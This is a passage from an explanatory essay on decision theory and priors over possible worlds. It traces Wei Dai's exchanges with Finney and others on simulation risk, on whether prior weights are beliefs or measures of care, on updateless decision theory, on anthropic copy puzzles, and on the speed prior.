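Even if an agent is almost certainly simulated, most of its choices stay the same, because a simulation that nobody interferes with gives it the same future as an unsimulated world. Being simulated matters only if the simulators might stop the simulation or change something before the agent benefits from its choice.

Suppose he can invest money that will double in 30 years, and he values money equally then and now. He should invest unless the chance that his record ends first is above 50%. If the simulators have a one in a million chance of stopping him each hour, the chance that they stop him within 30 years is about 23%, so he should still invest. He should spend the money now only if the hourly chance is above about one in 380,000. A one in a million chance of being stopped in the next hour is also far too small to affect whether he calls the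 mechanic, for which the threshold was 30%.

The risk of intervention may change over time. Wyeth expects interventions at "pivotal moments", which are easy to describe and matter to the simulators. Such moments become rarer, for the same reason that Hutter's numbers with short descriptions do, so an agent who sees nothing happen should eventually stop expecting an intervention, though this can take many years. Dai pointed out that simulators could keep the risk from falling by abandoning old runs and starting new ones from the latest unaltered record.

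The watchman might also try to please the simulators. Suppose he loses 10 by leaving a gate open, and he thinks they might reward him with 1,000 for it. He should leave it open if the chance of the reward is above 1%. Under S_Kt in the first example, he has about a one in a million chance of being simulated, so the reward would have to be above 10 million even if every simulator offered it. He must also subtract the chance that other simulators would punish him by the same amount for the same act. If the chances are 3% and 2.5%, the difference is 0.5%, and he should close the gate.

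Wyeth notes that a promised reward that never arrives is evidence against the simulation. A threat can remain credible longer, because an agent that always obeys never finds out whether it was real. One commenter suggests refusing on principle, since simulators gain nothing by threatening an agent that won't obey. Another replies that the agent still has to decide what is true before it can choose, and the simulators influence those beliefs.

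A commenter on Taylor's article makes the more practical suggestion that an agent should act as if it is unsimulated when the unsimulated agent can affect far more than its copies can. Suppose calling the mechanic prevents a flood that would cost a million, but a simulated watchman loses a reward of 100 by calling, and his simulation stops before the flood. The watchman should call unless he is more than 99.99% sure that he is simulated. With the numbers in the first example, his probability of being simulated is well above that threshold under M and far below it under S_Kt, so he should call under S_Kt but not under M.

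## Are the weights beliefs, or a measure of what one cares about?

The calculations about the pump, the quantum computer and the simulators all treated a prior's weights as probabilities. On that view, M and S can't both be right, so an agent can use the wrong one. Dai (2001) suggests in *relevance of the real measure* that a weight might instead express how much an agent cares about a world.

Dai's argument uses a bet. Suppose there are only two possible universes, A and B, with measures of 0.9 and 0.1. Their histories are identical until an experiment at time T, which gives the result "a" in A and "b" in B. Before T, someone offers you a bet in which you gain $10 if the result is "a" and lose $10 if it is "b".

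The usual answer is to accept, because the expected gain is 0.9 × $10 − 0.1 × $10 = $8. But if both universes exist, you will win $10 in A and lose $10 in B. Someone who cares only about what happens in B should refuse, even though they know both measures and have made no arithmetic error. Dai concludes that measure affects a decision only if it enters the agent's utility function, which gives the value the agent places on each outcome.

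Dai even allows someone to refuse when A has measure 1 and B has measure 0, because B would still exist as a mathematical structure. This is harder to accept, since it is unclear how anyone could lose $10 in a universe that isn't real. The rest of the argument doesn't depend on this case.

If Dai is right, Schmidhuber's main premise also matters less. Suppose a Great Programmer with limited resources runs all universes with FAST. Dai asks why that should make anyone care about each universe in proportion to its weight under S.

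### Weights and values can trade places

An agent who maximises expected utility chooses the act with the highest total of

weight of the world × value of the act's outcome in that world

added up over all worlds. If we double a world's weight and halve the value of everything that happens in it, the total for every act stays the same. Three agents who differ in this way all accept Dai's bet:

| Weight of A | Weight of B | Value of $1 in A | Value of $1 in B | Value of accepting |
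|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 9 − 1 = 8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 9 − 1 = 8 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 | 1/9 | 9 − 1 = 8 |

They also agree about every other bet on the experiment, so nobody could tell from their choices which of them thinks A is more likely and which cares more about A.

The same is true of M and S_Kt, because S_Kt differs from M only in dividing each program's weight by its running time. So someone who believes M, but values an event that takes t steps to compute at 1/t of its usual value, makes the same choices as someone who believes S_Kt. At the fork, where one program needed 2^50 steps and the other 2^20, this person would care roughly a billion times more about the world that is faster to compute.

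Rescaling fails when a weight is zero. S gives every endless history a probability of zero, while M gives some of them a positive weight. A believer in S can match the choices of a believer in M about events at any finite point in history, but no multiplier can give weight to an endless history as a whole.

In *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, Dai asks why people distinguish beliefs from values at all if the division between weights and values is so flexible, and tentatively suggests two reasons. One is that the distinction is convenient, because new information then changes only the beliefs. The other is that people who share a prior can tell each other their conclusions instead of all their evidence, so evolution may have favoured common priors and left most of our differences in our values. Easier communication is a practical reason to share a prior, but it doesn't show that the shared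 prior is true.

The calculation also assumes that what you want in one world doesn't depend on what happens in the others. Suppose you want your family to be safe in at least one of A and B. Saving them in A then matters only if they aren't safe in B, so we can't value the two worlds separately and add up the results.

### Can you ignore the world you will probably see?

Finney replied that measure is more than a label attached to a universe. He argued that your chance of experiencing the consequences of your choice in a universe is proportional to that universe's measure. A theory on which all universes exist needs this link to our experience, because without it the theory would predict nothing.

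He compared Dai's bettor to a person in a single universe who faces a 90% chance of one outcome and a 10% chance of another, but cares only about what happens in the unlikely case. Finney accepted that betting on the unlikely outcome would be rational in a sense, but thought it would have bad consequences in practice. At even odds, someone who always bet $10 on the unlikely outcome would lose an average of $8 per bet.

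Dai answered that the two cases differ because in a single universe, people who bet like this would soon die out. If all universes exist, they survive and do very well in the universes they care about, while Finney does well in the ones he cares about. Dai also responded to the possible objection that most people respect measure, saying that counting "most" people across universes already requires a measure.

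Finney accepted that there was some symmetry but thought measure broke it, because each of us is more likely to find ourselves in a high-measure world. Dai replied that people can care about things they will never observe. For example, they write wills and set up foundations, though they won't live to see the results.

The example of wills shows that people can value more than their own experience, but not that they can choose the probabilities. A man who wants his children to inherit his money will still prefer a lawyer who succeeds 90% of the time to one who succeeds 10% of the time. Dai would say that the 90% also reflects how much the man cares about different worlds, but the example alone gives no reason to think so.

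Finney also imagined a programmer who simulates two worlds with conscious inhabitants. Assigning the worlds the numbers 0.9 and 0.1 would change nothing for the inhabitants. Running the first world nine times as often might make its experiences more likely, but Finney didn't find this definition of measure helpful because it needs assumptions that seemed just as arbitrary. Dai answered that the inhabitants wouldn't notice the extra runs either, and that the repetition doesn't oblige them to care nine times as much about that world.

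They also disagreed about the purpose of expectations. Dai thought values should concern the external world, since otherwise everyone would rerun simulations of their favourite experiences. Finney pointed out that rerunning simulations could leave people exposed to unexpected threats, but he wouldn't rule out that it was the best thing to do. Dai maintained that it can't be best for everyone, and that a prediction without a theory of decisions is only a number attached to a statement.

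At the end of the exchange, Dai proposed dropping objective measure. Under his proposal, all possible universes exist, and measure is an "arbitrary and subjective choice" that expresses how much one cares about each. People would then use a theory of everything to work out how to act on the measure they had chosen. Someone who chose the speed prior, for example, should act as if large quantum computers were impossible.

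### Does an observer need the prior at all?

George Levy, another member of the list, thought the dispute over priors was irrelevant to an observer. In his view, a conscious life consists of states that may be scattered far apart in whatever computes them. The observer's own mental processes connect these states, so the order and weight that a prior gives to the underlying computation don't matter.

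This leaves a gap when one state has two possible successors, as when the watchman could wake in a red or a blue room. Both successors continue his thoughts equally well, so he can't tell from his mental processes which to expect. He still needs weights for the two transitions, which Müller's theory takes from M.

Levy also suggested that people who value only their own survival should calculate every probability on the assumption that they survive. Such a person might see no harm in arranging to survive only in worlds where a lottery ticket wins. Someone who also cares about their family should instead work overtime and buy life insurance. The example supports Dai on one point, because the two people can agree completely about what exists and still choose differently.

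### What an observation changes

In January 2002, after Dai had described adopting the speed prior as a way of caring little about slow universes, Finney asked how this could fit with evidence, and whether someone who saw a quantum computer fail would have discovered that they care about a certain kind of universe.

Dai answered that an observation changes only which universes you can still affect, not what you care about. After seeing the machine fail, you can no longer affect the universes in which it worked, so you can leave them out of your decision. The versions of you who saw it work can likewise leave out the universes in which it failed. The purpose of making and remembering observations is to reduce the number of universes you have to consider in each choice.

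We can check this on the $10 bet by dividing A into two worlds. In both the experiment will give "a", but a lamp shows a different colour:

| World | Weight | Lamp | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.05 | red | a |
| A2 | 0.85 | green | a |
| B | 0.10 | red | b |

Before you look at the lamp, accepting is worth $8, as before. If you see red, your choice can no longer affect A2, so accepting is worth 0.05 × $10 − 0.10 × $10, a loss of 50 cents, and you should refuse. Ordinary updating first rescales the remaining weights to 1/3 and 2/3, which gives an expected loss of $3.33. You should still refuse, because dividing both weights by the same number can't change which option is better.

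So an agent who treats the weights as a measure of what it cares about can respond to evidence in the same way as one who treats them as beliefs. For example, someone who cares very little about worlds that are slow to compute should still decide to buy a quantum computer after enough independent reports of a working one.

A reader of Dai's later article *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* raised a question about altruists. After a coin lands tails, an altruist may still care about the people in the worlds where it landed heads, but would give tails a probability of nearly 1. That probability therefore can't measure only how much the altruist cares. The reader suggested that it also reflects how much the altruist can influence each world. This fits Dai's account, in which the agent still cares about the worlds it can't affect.

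Dai developed this account into updateless decision theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). The agent treats the weights on possible world programs as part of its preferences, never updates them, and chooses its output by considering the consequences in every program that contains the agent. Its choices usually match those of an agent that updates, but not always. Suppose a very reliable predictor tosses a coin and asks you for $100 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $10,000 if it expects you would have paid on heads. After seeing heads, an ordinary updater refuses, while an updateless agent pays because a policy of paying is worth (−$100 + $10,000)/2, or $4,950, on average.

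### How free is the choice?

By April 2004, Dai held that being certain there is a multiverse, a collection containing all possible worlds, wouldn't change how anyone acts. Finney worked out why, using two worlds, A and B. Suppose you are 70% sure that only A exists and 30% sure that both exist, in which case you are equally likely to be in either. A then gets a probability of 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85, and B gets 0.15. Someone who is certain that both exist can choose the same numbers as weights and make all the same bets.

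Finney saw two possible problems with this. First, we may not be free to choose any measure, because there might be good philosophical arguments for particular ones. Second, if we are completely free, it is unclear how learning can work. Bayesian reasoning has fixed rules for changing probabilities after an observation, and it seems odd that someone who may choose any measure must still follow those rules.

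On the first problem, Dai had argued a few months earlier that even agreeing on the true measure wouldn't be enough. Suppose Alice and Bob agree that the measure M is objectively correct, but Bob uses a different one in his decisions because he cares more about other universes. Dai couldn't see what Alice could say to convince Bob that he was being irrational.

Dai also doubted that there is a true measure to find, since each universal machine has its own version of M. In *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, Dai (2007) adds that computation is only a small part of mathematics, so a prior over programs rules out many structures that might exist. Dai tried replacing M with a measure based on how briefly a formal set theory can describe each structure. But there are many set theories, and some possible structures, such as a device that decides the truth of every statement about sets, might not be describable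 in any of them.

Finney agreed that no argument for a particular measure could be conclusive, but he concluded only that we must remain uncertain which measure is correct. Even observation may not help, because people in a low-measure universe would still be there to observe it. Dai's difficulties with choosing a measure are compatible with Finney's view, because a lack of proof doesn't show that there is no correct measure.

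Finney's second problem has a better answer, which is that an agent may be free to choose the weights once but can't keep changing them without harming itself. Suppose you give A a weight of 0.9 and pay $8 for a ticket that pays $10 if the result is "a". The ticket is worth $9 to you. Then, without learning anything, you decide to care equally about both universes. The ticket is now worth $5 to you, so you sell it for $6 and lose $2 in both universes. An agent that keeps its original weights and drops the worlds it can't affect avoids this loss, and, as the lamp example showed, its choices usually match those of a Bayesian.

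### Ninety-one copies and a die

Under the absolute rule, or UDASSA, an agent also uses measure to estimate where it is. Dai had doubts about this use as early as February 2001, when *no need for anthropic reasoning* (Dai, 2001) described a hypothetical unconscious oracle that answers questions to improve social welfare. The oracle searches all possible worlds for copies of itself that face the same question, works out for each possible answer what would happen if they all gave it, and picks the best one, so it never needs to determine which copy it is.

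The physicist Jacques Mallah objected that measure is still needed, because the oracle looks only for copies with significant measure, and someone who bets on a coin has to know whether the heads worlds or the tails worlds have more measure. Dai replied that one can care about any property of the whole structure of computation. An agent can even ignore the conscious thoughts that its own calculations produce, and nobody can refute that choice on purely objective grounds.

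Dai (2007) supports the same point with a thought experiment in *against UD+ASSA, part 1*. A mad scientist has scanned your brain, destroying it, and now runs you on a computer. He throws a fair ten-sided die numbered 0 to 9. If it lands on 0, he makes 90 more copies of you. You must then guess whether it landed on 0, and if you are right, he will support your family. All the copies are identical and give the same answer.

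The ten possible worlds contain 100 copies of you, 91 of them in the world where the die landed on 0. If each copy counts equally, you should be 91% confident of 0. But guessing "not 0" gets your family the money in nine worlds instead of one, so Dai would guess that.

Finney suggested letting the copies live separate lives for a few days. You would then find it compelling that you are probably in the larger group, yet you would still ignore this when choosing for your family. He took this as a sign that the thought experiment was flawed. Dai concluded instead that if we ignore the probability even where it seems most convincing, we don't need it.

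Papaioannou pointed out that the conflict arises because the scientist copies you but not your family. If each copy received its own reward for a right answer, guessing "0" would reward 91 copies and guessing "not 0" only nine. A reader of Dai's later repost, *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, objected that under M, the program needs extra bits to pick out one of the copies, so making more copies might not raise the chance of 0.

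We can extend this objection to S. If all 91 copies are equally easy to find, then, as with the 1,024 blue rooms, they weigh as much together as one person under M, but only 1/91 as much under S:

| How the copies count | Chance that the die shows 0 | Best guess for the family | Best guess for a reward to each copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each copy counts fully | 91% | not 0 | 0 |
| The copies share one person's weight (M) | 10% | not 0 | not 0 |
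| The extra bits count twice (S) | 0.12% | not 0 | not 0 |

The last column weights each copy's reward by its measure. The chance of 0 ranges from almost nothing to 91%, but the best guess for the family never changes. So two agents can expect very different futures for themselves and still have no reason to act differently, as long as they care about something other than their own experience.

The decision in this example still depends on measure, though. "Not 0" is the better guess because nine worlds outweigh one when all ten have equal weight. If a prior gave the world with 0 more weight than the other nine together, Dai should change the answer. Mallah's objection therefore still holds for the weights of worlds, even if nobody needs a measure of observer-moments. Dai responded by interpreting those weights, too, as how much one cares about each world.

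After giving up UDASSA, Dai suggested in *What are the consequences of UD+ASSA?* (October 2007) that it might imply an ethical theory. Other things being equal, a follower would prefer to have a unique, easily found arrow pointing at them, because it would increase their measure, though it might not be worth spending resources on one. Treating the arrow as good for you only makes sense if you value measure.

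### Four interpretations of probability

In December 2009, Dai's *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* compared four interpretations of the weights on possible worlds. The last column applies them to the choice between M and S:

| Which worlds are real | What a weight means | Can someone be wrong to use S? |
|---|---|---|
| only one | belief about which one it is | yes |
| all of them | belief about which one I am in | yes |
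| all, but some more than others | how real the world is | yes |
| all of them | how much I care about the world | not about any fact |

Dai's main objection to all four interpretations was that they are arbitrary. A prior should represent complete ignorance, but anyone who looks at a particular version of M can work out which universal machine it uses, and it isn't clear where that information came from. We might have inherited useful assumptions through evolution, but then the same question applies to the prior from which evolution started. Dai leaned towards the fourth interpretation because people are allowed to have arbitrary values, but admitted that it might just move a hard problem into the theory of values, where it may never be solved.

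One reader objected that if weights are only preferences, a creationist and an atheist differ only in taste. The reader added that it would be more pleasant to adopt a "wishful thinking" prior and care only about worlds where everything goes well. Dai answered by asking whether the reader would put all their money into lottery tickets if someone proved that all possible worlds are real. If not, they already care about the worlds in which they lose.

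This answer rebuts the idea that people would change their behaviour as soon as they accepted Dai's view, but it doesn't explain what would be wrong with someone who cared only about the winning worlds. That person would spend everything on tickets and be ruined in nearly all worlds, as we would normally count them. Dai can say only that most of us don't have such values.

The reader also objected that wishful thinking had failed when they tried it in the past, and that their memories fitted a simple world. Someone else asked whether it still means anything that a coin has come up heads about half the time.

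On Dai's interpretation, past frequencies can still guide action, because someone who cares mostly about simple worlds will prepare for the coin to behave as before. But that person can't explain why their own past was so orderly. If every possible history exists and none is more likely than another, there are also people with the same values who remember nothing but chaos. Finney's view explains the orderly past, because a typical observer should expect one if simple worlds have more measure. This is the main reason to keep treating the weights as beliefs when the question is what to expect. As an account of how to act, Dai's interpretation is consistent, and no choice can refute it.

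### Can a measure of care be a bad one?

If the weights are beliefs, the argument over M and S is about a fact. If Schmidhuber is right that long computations are less likely to happen, an agent who uses M would spend money on quantum computers that fail. If the weights instead measure what one cares about, an agent who uses M and one who uses S would still buy different computers, but neither would be mistaken. A speed prior can also have a very high log loss in worlds that are slow to compute, and someone who doesn't care about those worlds can accept that.

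People can still criticise either choice. Dai thought choosing the weights would become a question for moral philosophy, and the speed prior looks odd as a moral view. If two people suffer equally, but one lives in a world that takes 2^30 times as long to compute, an agent that uses S_Kt to weight its concern counts that person's pain about a billionth as much as the other's. Dai saw no reason to care less about slow worlds, but thought that preferring fast ones needed no more justification than preferring abstract art.

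M has a similar problem, because it discounts people whose worlds need longer programs. Dai later suggested that this can be seen as fair if we treat every endless string of random bits as a separate program tape and care equally about what each tape produces. A simple world then counts for more only because more tapes compute it. This defence still depends on the choice of machine. It also doesn't support a speed prior, because a slow program takes up as many tapes as a fast one of the same length.

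Someone who cares about worlds in proportion to M and someone who cares about them in proportion to a speed prior can also benefit from trading. Suppose they bet $10 at even odds on whether a large quantum computer will work, with the first gaining money in the worlds where it works and the second in the worlds where it fails. If the weights are beliefs, at least one of them has misjudged the odds, but if the weights measure how much each person cares, each has moved money into the worlds that matter more to them, and both are right to accept the bet.
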